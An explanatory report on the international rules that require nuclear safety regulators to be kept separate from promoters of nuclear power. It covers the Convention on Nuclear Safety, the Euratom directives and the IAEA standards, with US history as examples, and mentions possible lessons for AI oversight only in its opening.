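# International rules requiring nuclear safety regulators to be independent, and whether AI oversight could use the same method

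## Why nuclear regulators were separated from nuclear promoters

A nuclear safety regulator is the public authority that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and can order them to close. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, requires its members to keep this regulator separate from the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. Almost every state with nuclear power has joined. The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, support this duty, as do reviews in which officials from other countries examine how a state regulates its plants. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), because a ministry that oversees AI developers may also have the job of helping their industry grow.

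### Who does what

The licence holder, the company or public utility with permission to build or run a plant, has the primary responsibility for safety, because a regulator that took over running a plant would end up inspecting its own work. The United States follows this rule closely enough that the industry's own safety organisation wrote a section of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

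The regulator's job is to check on the licence holder. *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the U.S. Department of State's explanation of the treaty to the Senate, lists what each country's legal framework must provide: national safety requirements, a ban on running a plant without a licence, inspections, and enforcement, up to suspending or revoking the licence.

The job of promoting nuclear power usually belongs to an energy or industry ministry, which may fund reactor research, help companies sell reactors abroad, or set a target for how much nuclear electricity the country should produce. These are ordinary government aims, and the case for separating regulators from promoters doesn't depend on thinking nuclear power is a bad idea.

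The IAEA advises states to keep nuclear regulation separate from promotion, but it does some of both itself. Its Technical Cooperation programme supports the development of nuclear power, among other things, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in *Nuclear Safety* (2010). The agency also writes safety standards, sends expert missions to examine regulators and plants, and serves as the Convention's secretariat. Its conflict of interest is milder than that of a national ministry with both roles, because the IAEA cannot license or close a reactor.

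### A shutdown during an oil shortage

The conflict is easiest to see in an expensive decision. On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because its staff had learned that an engineering firm, Stone and Webster, had used an unsound method to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes. Denton (1979), the NRC's head of reactor regulation, explained the danger in a letter to a company president in Maine who had telegraphed President Carter about the closures. He said an earthquake that could reasonably be expected during the plants' lifetimes might break a pipe and drain the reactor's coolant, and might also damage the systems needed to shut the plant down safely.

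Closing nuclear plants meant burning more oil when oil was already in short supply. Iranian exports had stopped around Christmas, taking 5 to 5.5 million barrels a day off the world market, and other producers had made up only about 3.5 million. Schlesinger warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to President Carter* that there could be real shortages the following winter if the cuts lasted through the summer. In *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, an internal NRC memo, Kenneke (1979) put the cost of replacement power at about $160,000 to $450,000 a day for each reactor. The same memo included Energy Department estimates that replacing each reactor's power would take 22,100 to 23,400 extra barrels of oil a day.

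Denton told reporters that the law did not allow the NRC to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions, according to the Fort Myers News-Press report *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979). But the day after the order, one commissioner asked the staff what the closures would cost each region and how far the agency might relax its standards. Kenneke replied that the staff did not propose to reduce the plants' safety margins, and that nobody at the agency was weighing the earthquake risk against the cost of staying closed.

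The NRC also came under pressure from outside. Witnesses for Stone and Webster told Congress that there were safe alternatives to closure, and in June the NRC (1979) explained to Congressman John Dingell why it had rejected them. Running the reactors at lower power would leave temperatures and pressures unchanged, so the pipes would be under the same stress. An "earthquake watch" would not help because nobody could forecast earthquakes. Extra staff at the plants might help after an earthquake but would not strengthen the pipes.

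(One caution about this case: the Three Mile Island accident, in which about half of a Pennsylvania reactor's core melted, happened on 28 March, two weeks after the order. The order itself owed nothing to the accident. The agency's firmness in April and June may have owed a good deal to it.)

If the order had needed the signature of the official who was also managing the oil shortage, that official would have had an output target to meet and a respectable reason to delay signing. Nobody knew that the pipes would fail, and a fresh analysis might have cleared them within weeks. If the official had waited for that analysis, it would have been very hard for anyone to show afterwards that the target was the reason. The usual remedy is to separate the jobs, because telling one person to be impartial leaves the target in place.

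### One agency with both jobs

For twenty years, the United States had a single agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue its nuclear weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of nuclear power. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these functions proved incompatible in a single agency. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so they were judging their employer's predecessor, though they credit the AEC with careful work on many of its rules.

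In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the agency's budget before a congressional committee that doubted industry was making progress. To show that it was, Strauss said he planned to attend the reactor's groundbreaking ceremony in August.

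The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and on 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a construction permit. They marked it "conditional," meaning that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, conceded that the agency would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program."

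According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC considered promotion more urgent than regulation, but not more important. Safety questions were matters of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that engineers would answer them in time than that companies would build reactors without encouragement.

Congress considered splitting the AEC as early as 1956. Staff of the committee that oversaw the agency advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. Congress settled for more openness. From 1957, the expert panel had a basis in statute, its licensing reports were made public, and every reactor application got a public hearing. The AEC also partly separated regulation from its other work, putting it under a separate director in 1961 and moving the regulatory staff to a different location in 1963. But the same commissioners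 still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety.

The dispute over emergency cooling showed the limits of that arrangement. If a reactor loses its normal coolant, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core with water before it melts. Through most of the 1960s, the AEC treated the containment building around the reactor as the last line of defence. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could breach the building, so safety depended heavily on the emergency system. The agency had little experimental evidence that the system worked, and it was diverting money from the relevant safety research to its fast breeder programme.

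Then, in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran tests on a small simulated core. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The result undermined the calculations that the AEC had relied on, though it did not prove that working plants would fail, because the model was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed in other ways. The agency was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. It tried to keep the results private, even from its own oversight committee in Congress, and hurried out interim rules in June 1971 that would require some plants to run at lower temperatures. The hearings that followed took up 135 days and exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts.

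Promoting nuclear power may have led the AEC to decide safety questions wrongly, though the evidence for this is suggestive at best. There is much better evidence for a second harm, that outsiders could no longer tell whether its safety decisions were right. Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, and because the AEC was secretive, outsiders had no more reason to believe its sound decisions than its poor ones.

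By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promoting and regulating it belonged in different agencies, according to the NRC's *Our History*, though they did not all want the same thing from the change. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and on 19 January 1975 the AEC's work passed to the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

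So when the pipe problem surfaced in 1979, the NRC was responsible for the pipes and the Energy Department for the oil shortage. James Schlesinger was the Energy Secretary who wrote to Carter about Iranian oil. As AEC chairman in 1971, he had told the nuclear industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its battles.

### From Chernobyl to a treaty

The American split did not bind other countries. For decades governments treated nuclear safety as a matter for each state alone, and the IAEA's publications on the subject were recommendations. This did not change immediately after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. That September the French delegate told the IAEA's General Conference that states could neither share nor delegate the power to regulate safety, and the United States and United Kingdom made similar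 statements. The legal scholar Michel Montjoie, who recounts this in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 96* (2015), nevertheless credits the accident with opening the way to a binding treaty.

Work began five years later, in September 1991, when the IAEA's members asked its secretariat to draft elements of a possible convention. Representatives of more than 50 countries helped develop it, and an expert working group met seven times between 1992 and 1994. More than 80 countries attended the conference that approved the final text on 17 June 1994. The treaty needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including at least 17 from states with a reactor that had already run. The second condition prevented countries without reactors from bringing the treaty into force on their own.

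The negotiators most needed states with weak reactors to join. According to the U.S. Department of State, older Soviet-designed plants posed a greater risk than newer designs, and several countries depended on them for power. A treaty with detailed technical standards would have put those countries in breach on the day they joined, so they would probably have stayed out. The negotiators therefore wrote an "incentive convention", a treaty of general principles that a state could accept first and fully meet later.

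Under the rule on existing plants, a state must review its reactors and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it must plan to close the plant, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date.

Separately from the treaty, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Part of the American effort went into building up the capacity and standing of those countries' regulators. The U.S. Department of State saw the treaty as a political complement to this aid, a way to get governments to back their new regulators. Article 8 serves that purpose by requiring governments to keep the regulator's functions "effectively separated" from the promotion of nuclear energy.

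The approach succeeded in getting states to join. GAO found that by 2010 every country with an operating civil power reactor was a party to the convention. But its principles are general, so it is hard to say exactly when a state has broken one. Japan, a party from the start, left its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

### Binding, non-binding and peer review

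People often confuse these three terms, and an example shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a government dismisses its chief regulator after an expensive shutdown and gives the job to the energy minister.

If the state is a party to the Convention, it has very likely broken international law. The Convention is binding, so the state owes the duty to the other parties even if it no longer finds the duty convenient. However, no one can enforce it. The Convention has no sanctions, and its only procedure for resolving disagreements about what it requires is for the parties to consult one another at a meeting.

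The government has also departed from the IAEA's safety standards, which describe an independent regulator in far more detail than the treaty does. The standards bind only states that have written them into their own legislation or accepted them in another agreement. They can be so specific partly because states object less to exacting requirements that they are free to ignore.

*Peer review* is a procedure that can accompany either kind of rule. Officials from other states read the government's report or visit the regulator, then ask questions and record their findings. The Convention legally requires each party to submit a report at least every three years and answer for it before the other parties in a closed meeting. An IAEA mission visits a national regulator only when the state asks for one. In both cases, the reviewers cannot reinstate the dismissed official or impose a penalty, but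 they can make the government explain itself to people who do the same job elsewhere and are hard to mislead.

Nuclear lawyers have long disputed whether that is enough. Montjoie points out that states have accepted much stronger compliance procedures in other fields, such as chemical weapons and trade, and asks whether the weaker nuclear procedures are a real defect or simply a result of leaving safety to each state.

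## What the treaty clause and its stricter European version require

Article 8 of the Convention sets out the rule on regulators in two sentences. The first covers the regulator's powers and resources, and the second covers its separation from the promotion of nuclear energy. The surrounding articles partly determine how much Article 8 requires of a government.

### Articles 2, 7, 8 and 9

Article 2 defines a regulatory body by its powers. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text* (1994), a copy of the treaty, the term means "any body or bodies" that a state has given legal authority to license nuclear plants and to regulate them, from siting to decommissioning. The plural lets a country divide the work between several authorities. If a government sets up an expert safety agency but has the energy minister sign the licences, the minister holds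 some of the authority that defines a regulatory body. On the most natural reading, the minister's licensing work must therefore be separate from promotion too.

The same article limits the Convention to land-based civil power plants and the facilities on their sites that handle or store radioactive material. A government could leave its research reactors, or a fuel factory elsewhere, under the energy ministry without breaking the treaty.

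Article 7 lists what national law must provide but does not specify who writes the safety requirements. The regulator, parliament or a ministry could write them. The choice matters because inspectors who faithfully apply weak rules will approve plants that are not safe enough.

Under the first paragraph of Article 8, a state must "establish or designate" a regulatory body to carry out those laws, and must give it adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The state can designate an existing body instead of creating a new one. Whether the body's resources are adequate depends on the responsibilities the state has assigned to it. A regulator with enough engineers to oversee two ageing reactors may have far too few once the government approves six more reactors, and the state would then have to provide more staff even though nobody had cut the regulator's budget.

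The second paragraph requires each state to take "appropriate steps" to secure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The word "using" is important where the state owns the power company. A finance ministry that holds the shares and wants the dividend may have no interest in nuclear power itself, but the utility it owns does use nuclear energy.

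Article 9 obliges the state to make sure the licence holder meets its prime responsibility for safety, so after an accident a government could not tell its neighbours that the matter was purely between them and the operator.

### What Article 8 leaves open

Article 8 does not use the word "independence". It requires separate functions, which is less than requiring separate organisations, since two offices in one building can have different functions. An agency like the old AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, is the plainest example of what the clause is meant to prevent. A very literal reading of "any other body" would exempt such an agency, because there would be no other body to separate it from, but that reading would be hard to defend.

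"Appropriate steps" also gives governments some leeway. If a state passed a sensible law and a minister pressured the regulator anyway, the state could argue that it had met its obligation. The first paragraph of Article 8 has no such qualifier and requires the state to provide adequate authority and resources. If a government underfunds its regulator, that paragraph is a firmer basis for complaint than the one on separation.

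The article does not specify who sets the regulator's budget, who appoints its leaders, how long they serve or when a government may dismiss them. A breach would be easy to prove if a government made its energy minister the chief regulator, but much harder if it appointed a more compliant person to the job. Another state would then have to show that the change had destroyed the separation in practice or left the regulator without adequate authority.

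The separation rule in the second paragraph is also limited to pressure from those who promote or use nuclear energy. It does not cover a minister who wants every reactor closed and presses the regulator to find reasons, though that pressure can corrupt a safety decision just as much.

Treaty lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Official commentary on Article 8 is thin. The U.S. Department of State told the Senate in 1995 that the Convention set no standards and instead required states to take "appropriate steps" intended to ensure safety. Yet its summary of Article 8 omitted "appropriate steps", which it kept when describing several other articles, and said that parties must ensure the functions are effectively separated. The omission may have been loose drafting. Readers also seem to easily take separation to mean independence.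 A legal summary by legalblog.ie's *Nuclear Safety [EU]* goes further than the State Department and describes the Convention as requiring an "independent regulatory body", a phrase that isn't in the treaty.

The rule can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a state complies if one set of officials regulates, another promotes nuclear energy, and the law gives each its own tasks. This fits the word "functions" and the history of the treaty, which negotiators deliberately kept general so that states with weak systems could join. On a broad reading, the promoters must also be unable to steer safety decisions in practice, whether by giving orders, withholding money or threatening someone's job. This reading gives meaning to the word "effective". It also fits the requirement of adequate authority, which would mean little if a promoter could overrule the regulator. The preamble also supports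 the broad reading, because it refers states to international safety guidelines for current good practice, and the IAEA's standards treat independence as much more than an organisational matter.

The broad reading is probably the better one, because a separation that an energy minister can cancel with a telephone call is not effective in any ordinary sense. But no court has jurisdiction under the Convention to adopt that reading, so a government that prefers the narrow one can go on defending it.

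### Five arrangements

Suppose the regulator is a division of the energy ministry, which also promotes nuclear power. The treaty's wording implies that the promoter is another body, but here the regulator and the promoter are in the same ministry. A defender of the narrow reading could still point to the division's separate office and staff, and perhaps to a statute giving its head sole power over licences. If the minister can overrule the division head, the arrangement fails on either reading. If the law prevents that, the arrangement might pass the narrow reading but would fail the broad one, because the same minister would still control staff promotions and office budgets for both the regulator and the promoter.

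Moving the division into its own agency, which reports to the energy minister, satisfies the narrow reading because there are now two bodies with different functions. Whether it satisfies the broad reading depends on what "reports to" means. A minister who only receives the agency's annual report and presents it to parliament has little control over the agency, but one who can issue instructions or replace the director at will has as much control as before.

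In most countries, an agency that reports to the environment minister meets the requirement under both readings, because the minister doesn't sell reactors or have an electricity target to meet. This could change if the government made the environment ministry responsible for cutting carbon emissions and counted on new reactors to do it, since the treaty's test is what a body does, not what it is called.

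The narrow and broad readings differ most over an agency that is legally separate but has its budget set by the ministry that promotes nuclear power. On the narrow reading, setting a budget is not a regulatory function, so the agency is still separate and the only question is whether it has enough money. On the broad reading, the arrangement threatens the regulator's independence even in years when the budget is generous, because the regulator knows who will decide the next one. Another government would struggle to prove that this had influenced the regulator. A budget cut after an expensive shutdown looks suspicious, but finance ministries cut budgets for many reasons, and if a regulator avoids ordering expensive shutdowns for fear of a cut, there is no cut to point to as evidence.

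The last case is a commission whose draft rules go to the head of government for review before they take effect, an arrangement the United States adopted for the NRC in 2025. On the narrow reading, a president or prime minister who runs the whole government is not a body concerned with promotion, and the commission still has its own functions. On the broad reading, compliance depends on what the reviewers check. If they check only that a rule is lawful and consistent with other legislation, the commission's judgement on safety stands. But if the head of government has set a target for new reactors and the reviewers ask whether a rule would delay those reactors, the review brings promotion into the regulator's work. It also matters whether the review covers only general rules or also individual licences, where a single company's plant is at stake.

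Malta's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2007) combine regulatory independence with government control. Malta has no nuclear plants, and its Radiation Protection Board deals mainly with the consequences of accidents abroad. In its regulatory role, the board must act free from the direction or control of any person or authority. However, a proviso to the same rule puts it under the "general direction and control" of the Prime Minister, who may also give it general written directions in the public interest. One could read this as letting the Prime Minister set policy but not decide cases, though the regulations do not state this so clearly.

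### What another state can do

A government that suspects a breach can raise it when the parties discuss one another's reports. Those debates are confidential, so the government raising the breach cannot use them to embarrass the other in public. The parties publish a summary of each meeting, but they adopt it by consensus, so the criticized government can try to block any sentence that names it.

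A party can also ask for an extraordinary meeting, which takes place only if a majority of the parties support the request. If parties disagree about what Article 8 means, the Convention requires them to consult but provides no further procedure. The International Court of Justice could hear the dispute only if it had jurisdiction on some other basis.

Rewriting the article would be harder still. Under Article 32 of the Convention, any party may propose an amendment, but it goes forward only if the meeting adopts it by consensus or votes by a two-thirds majority to send it to a diplomatic conference. That makes it difficult to add a rule on dismissals if governments that want to keep the power to dismiss object.

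### The European directive

EU member states have a second set of duties under the law of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has its own founding treaty. In June 2009 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopted *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom*. A directive binds states to a result and leaves each of them to write the details into national law. This one covers more than the Convention does, including research reactors and plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it. In 2014, after Fukushima, ministers rewrote much of it in *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom*, which states had to put into national law by August 2017.

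Article 5 of the directive is the counterpart of the Convention's Article 8.

| Subject | Convention, Article 8 | Directive, Article 5, in 2009 | Directive, Article 5, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promoters and users | Effective separation of functions | Functional separation | Functional separation, and no seeking or taking of instructions from them |
| Independence | No mention | The purpose of separation | A duty in its own right |
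| Money | Adequate | Whatever the regulator needs for its obligations | A dedicated and appropriate budget, which the regulator manages |
| Staff | Adequate | Whatever the regulator needs for its obligations | An appropriate number, with suitable qualifications and experience |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No rule | Procedures to prevent and resolve them |
| Publishing safety information | No rule | A general duty to inform the public, in Article 8 | No clearance needed from any other body, subject to interests such as security |
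| Enforcement | Adequate authority | Power to act, including suspending a plant's operation | Power to "propose or carry out" enforcement |
| Appointment and dismissal of leaders | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The most important change in 2014 was to make independence itself the duty, with separation as one means to it. The 2009 version required states to separate the regulator *in order to* make it independent, so a government could claim to comply by showing that the regulator was formally separate. The amended version requires the state to ensure "effective independence from undue influence" in the regulator's decisions, and separation is only one of six things that national law must require for that purpose. The Commission, the EU executive that enforces the directive, can therefore argue that a regulator lacks independence even where all six are in place. A government would probably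 reply that meeting the six requirements is enough. The text better supports the Commission, since the general duty comes first and the list serves it.

"Undue influence" also covers more than influence by promoters. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's 2014 directive mentions "changing political, economic or societal conditions", which would include pressure from a minister who wants to close reactors as well as from one who wants to build them. The preamble also leaves governments free to issue general policy guidelines. Preambles help with interpretation but do not create duties.

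The rule on publication addresses the kind of secrecy that surrounded the AEC's cooling tests. A European regulator with similar results could publish them without asking the energy ministry, unless publication would harm a recognised interest such as security.

The directive settles whether three of the five arrangements are lawful. A division of the energy ministry that takes orders from the minister breaks the ban on instructions. So does a separate agency that follows the energy minister's instructions on a licence, although it may still send the minister its annual report. The agency under the environment minister remains lawful. Whether the promoting ministry may control the budget remains unclear. The regulator must have and manage its own appropriate budget, but the article doesn't specify who sets the amount. The head of government's review is even less clear. The ban on instructions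 applies only to bodies concerned with promotion or use, so an objector would probably need to rely on the general duty of independence and show that the review went beyond policy guidelines.

The 2014 version is weaker than the one it replaced in one respect. The original required the regulator to have the power to suspend a plant's operation. The regulator now needs only the power to "propose or carry out" enforcement, according to the consolidated text from the Council of the European Union. National law must still make suspension possible where appropriate, but a government may apparently have the regulator recommend a shutdown and leave someone else to order it. The general duty of independence ought to rule out giving that decision to the energy minister, but it is less clear whether it rules out giving it to the cabinet. Under such an arrangement, shutting the five American reactors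 in 1979 would have required permission from the people managing the oil shortage.

### What the Commission found

The European Commission has twice reported on how governments apply the directive. In *Implementation of Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2015), which assessed the original version, it found that some regulators were departments of ministries and others were structurally independent of the government. It did not treat the ministerial departments as breaches, because the directive required only functional separation. It was concerned that shortcomings in regulators' powers and resources might endanger their independence. It also found that some technical organisations advising regulators ran nuclear installations or did some work for licence holders, and that governments did not always explain how they kept those interests apart.

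The second report, the European Commission's *progressi compiuti nell'attuazione della direttiva 2009/71/Euratom* (2022), concluded that states were carrying out their duties well overall. It described three main kinds of regulator: an independent authority that reports to the government, president or prime minister; an independent authority supervised by a ministry with no role in promoting or using nuclear energy; and a unit with its own clear mandate inside such a ministry. The Commission preferred regulators with their own legal personality, but presented this as a step beyond what the directive required.

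Only a few states had specific legal provisions requiring an adequate budget for the regulator, and several reported trouble attracting or keeping qualified staff. Rules on conflicts of interest often did not cover senior people moving between the regulator and the nuclear industry. The European Commission suggested that governments reconsider appointing senior regulators to the management or supervisory bodies of licence holders, or at least have special rules for the practice. Such appointments are an obvious conflict of interest, yet the Commission was still giving this advice five years after the deadline for new conflict-of-interest rules.

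It also recommended clear legal grounds and procedures for appointing, suspending and dismissing a regulator's leaders. This is sensible but not binding. A European government that replaced its chief regulator after an unwelcome decision would break no specific rule in the directive, and its critics would again have to rely on the general duty of independence.

### Reviews every ten years

The directive also makes international reviews, which are otherwise voluntary, an obligation under EU law. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its own nuclear safety laws and regulator, then invite reviewers from abroad to examine the relevant parts. It must share the results with the other member states and the Commission. In practice, governments use the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) for these reviews, which sends missions to national regulators.

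Governments have largely complied. According to the European Commission, every member state had hosted a first mission by March 2022, two of them after postponements during the pandemic, and all but three had arranged follow-up missions. The Commission paid part of the cost, contributing €1.8 million to the programme between 2011 and 2015. Mission reports regularly appeared on the IAEA's website, but governments did not always send them to the Commission, although the directive requires it.

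States must hold the review, but they do not have to follow the reviewers' recommendations. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's 2009 directive describes these reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and leaves each state free to choose which parts of its system to open to the reviewers. A government worried about how reviewers would judge its regulator's independence could in principle keep that topic out of the review. The Commission has encouraged states to host full reviews, partly because a country hosting a limited one chooses to leave some issues out.

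Oddly, the directive is stricter about a second kind of review, which ministers added in 2014. At least every six years, member states examine one another's plants on a single technical subject. The first round, in 2017 and 2018, was about how operators manage ageing reactors. The directive requires appropriate follow-up to the findings, so a country must act if foreign experts find a weakness in the way it checks old cables. But if foreign experts find that the energy ministry has too much influence over the regulator, the article on reviews requires only that the government share the result. The general duty of independence still applies, and a critical report would be useful evidence in a case about it.

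### Enforcement through the EU Court

The directive's main legal advantage over the Convention is that it is enforceable. If the Commission thinks a state has failed to comply, it sends a letter of formal notice, followed by a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach and a deadline. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can rule against the state and eventually fine it for ignoring the judgment. Because the Commission can bring the case, no other government has to risk a quarrel by doing so. Citizens can also complain to the Commission, which drew on such complaints for its 2022 report.

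The Commission has used the procedure, but the cases it has announced are about missing legislation. Belgium had not notified any measures to transpose the 2014 amendments by the August 2017 deadline, so the Commission sent it a formal letter that December. Belgium notified some measures in February 2018, but gaps remained, and the Commission issued a reasoned opinion in June (European Commission, *June infringements package*, 2018). The same day, it sent formal letters to Poland and Spain because their transposition was incomplete.

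Two related directives from the Council of the European Union have similar rules on separation. *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011) covers regulators of radioactive waste, and *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) covers authorities for radiation protection. In June 2018 the European Commission (2018) sent formal letters to Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Malta for incorrectly transposing parts of the waste directive into national law. It did not announce which parts, so it is unclear whether they included the separation rule.

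Some cases on radiation protection went further. The Commission decided in July 2019 to take Italy to the Court for failing to transpose the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Italy before Court for failure to transpose EU rules on protection* (2019). It decided in April 2022 to take Portugal to the Court for incomplete transposition, according to Agence Europe's *Portugal referred to EU Court of Justice for incomplete transposition* (2022). That was more than four years after the transposition deadline and more than two years after the Commission's reasoned opinion, which would be too slow to help a regulator under pressure over a particular reactor.

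None of these announcements identifies a dispute over a nuclear regulator's independence, and no known judgment addresses that question. The announcements are only part of the Commission's enforcement record, so a case may exist, but it would not be surprising if there were none. The Commission can fairly easily prove that a country has failed to pass a law, but to prove undue influence it would need to know how officials reached particular decisions. The best witnesses would often be regulators whose careers depended on that country's government.

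The Commission also has a mixed role. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes it responsible for promoting and facilitating nuclear research in the member states. The Commission does not license reactors, so its conflict is much less direct than a national energy ministry's, but a strict critic could fairly raise it.

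The Commission will also have less routine information in future. The 2009 directive required governments to report on their compliance every three years. The 2014 amendments reduced this to two reports, due in 2014 and 2020, partly to save paperwork. The European Commission (2022) said its assessment of the second set was the last that the directive requires, and recommended that governments continue to report on the weak areas. If they don't, the Commission will depend more heavily on complaints, the reviews held every ten years, and what governments tell the other parties to the Convention.

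## How IAEA safety standards define an independent regulator

Unlike the Convention and the Euratom directive, the IAEA's safety standards specify who should set a nuclear regulator's budget. They also cover what expertise the regulator needs, whom it should inform and who should check its work.

### Fundamentals, requirements and guides

The IAEA safety standards have three levels. The top level is one short book, *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which sets out a single safety objective and ten principles in language that ministers can follow. The second level, the Safety Requirements, states what governments, regulators and companies "shall" do. The main requirements document on regulators is *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 1. The third level, the Safety Guides, recommends ways to meet the requirements and uses the word "should".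 The guide with the most on independence is *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), known as GSG-12.

A government has more room to depart from a guide than from a requirement. Guides recommend measures "or equivalent alternative measures", so a government that ignored the advice on budgets could argue that it protected its regulator equally well another way. A government that falls short of a requirement is expected to correct the shortfall.

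IAEA staff and outside consultants draft the safety standards. Committees of experts, whom any member state may nominate, review the drafts, and every member state may comment. The Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior government officials appointed by the IAEA's Director General, must then endorse the text. The Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, also approved the *Fundamental Safety Principles* in September 2006. Of the 23 contributors the IAEA lists for that book, 15 worked for national nuclear or radiation regulators. Regulators have an interest in rules that favour strong regulators, but governments had a chance to object.

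The standards bind the IAEA in its own work, and they bind states in any operation that the IAEA assists. Otherwise each state decides whether to adopt them, and many have used them in their national regulations. They matter even to states that haven't, because IAEA missions assess regulators against them.

### Principle 2

Under Principle 2 of the *Fundamental Safety Principles*, governments must establish and sustain a legal framework for safety, "including an independent regulatory body". Because the framework must be sustained, a government that created a good regulator ten years ago but then let its salaries fall until the best engineers left would no longer meet the principle.

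The explanatory text under the principle makes the government responsible for adopting the necessary laws and setting up the regulator. The regulator must have adequate legal authority, competence, staff and money. It must inform the public about safety and about how it regulates, and consult people who live near a plant. It must also be "effectively independent of the licensee and of any other body", so that interested parties cannot put undue pressure on it.

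This principle goes well beyond Article 8 of the Convention, because "any other body" includes a ministry that wants every reactor closed. The IAEA guide GSG-12 defines interested parties to include elected officials, industry, trade unions, campaign groups, the news media and neighbouring states. All of them may speak to the regulator. The principle rules out only "undue" pressure, without defining the word.

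When a government runs reactors itself, Principle 2 also requires the branch that holds the licence to be clearly distinct from, and effectively independent of, the branches that regulate.

### The requirements in GSR Part 1

To put the principle into practice, Requirement 3 of GSR Part 1 obliges the government to establish a regulator "through the legal system" and give it the authority, competence and resources to do its statutory job. A minister's memo creating a safety office would not meet this requirement, and the next minister could withdraw the memo.

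Under Requirement 4 of GSR Part 1, the regulator must be effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose duties or interests could unduly influence those decisions. This goes further than the narrow reading of Article 8, under which the treaty requires only functional separation.

Paragraph 2.7 accepts that an independent regulator will not be entirely separate from the rest of government, but obliges the government to make sure that it can do its job without undue pressure. Paragraph 2.8 lists what the regulator needs for this:

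- enough authority and enough competent staff;
- enough money for its responsibilities;
- the ability to make its own judgements throughout a plant's life, including during an accident;
- freedom from political and economic pressure, whether it comes from government departments, licence holders or anyone else;
- the ability to give independent advice to the government, up to the highest level;
- direct contact with foreign regulators and international organisations.

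Paragraph 2.9 bars governments from giving the regulator other responsibilities that conflict with regulating safety, which rules out an agency like the old AEC. Paragraph 2.10 bars the regulator's staff from having any interest in the plants or companies they regulate beyond what the work requires. Paragraph 2.11 repeats the rule that when a government agency runs its own plants, the regulator must be independent of that agency.

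The item on pressure requires the regulator to be "free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions". No government can guarantee this in the literal sense, because an agency that may have to close reactors during an oil shortage will feel pressure whatever its statute provides. A more sensible reading is that pressure may exist but must not change the regulator's decisions. The opening words of paragraph 2.8 support this reading, since they concern "undue influences on its decision making".

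### Money, law, expertise and openness

GSG-12 adds the most detail on funding. It recommends that the regulator's budget be set and approved only by government agencies that are "effectively neutral", not by those that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology. A legally separate regulator therefore fails the guide's test if its budget comes from the ministry that promotes nuclear power, a case the treaty and the directive leave in doubt. A regulator may also fail if its budget comes from a finance ministry that owns the shares of a state power company, because that ministry has an interest in keeping the company's reactors running.

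The regulator may charge fees to the companies it oversees, but its budget should not depend on fines. The IAEA guide gives no reason, but a regulator that depended on fines would profit from finding violations, and companies would raise that conflict of interest whenever it found one. Once the government has set the total budget, the regulator should decide how to divide the money among its activities.

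The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of experts from regulators, research institutes and industry, also advises on regulatory independence. Its reports are opinions and not part of the standards. Its report on this subject, the IAEA's *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17, 2003), predates the current requirements but remains in circulation. A Spanish edition, the IAEA's *Independencia en la adopción de decisiones en materia de reglamentación*, appeared in 2022.

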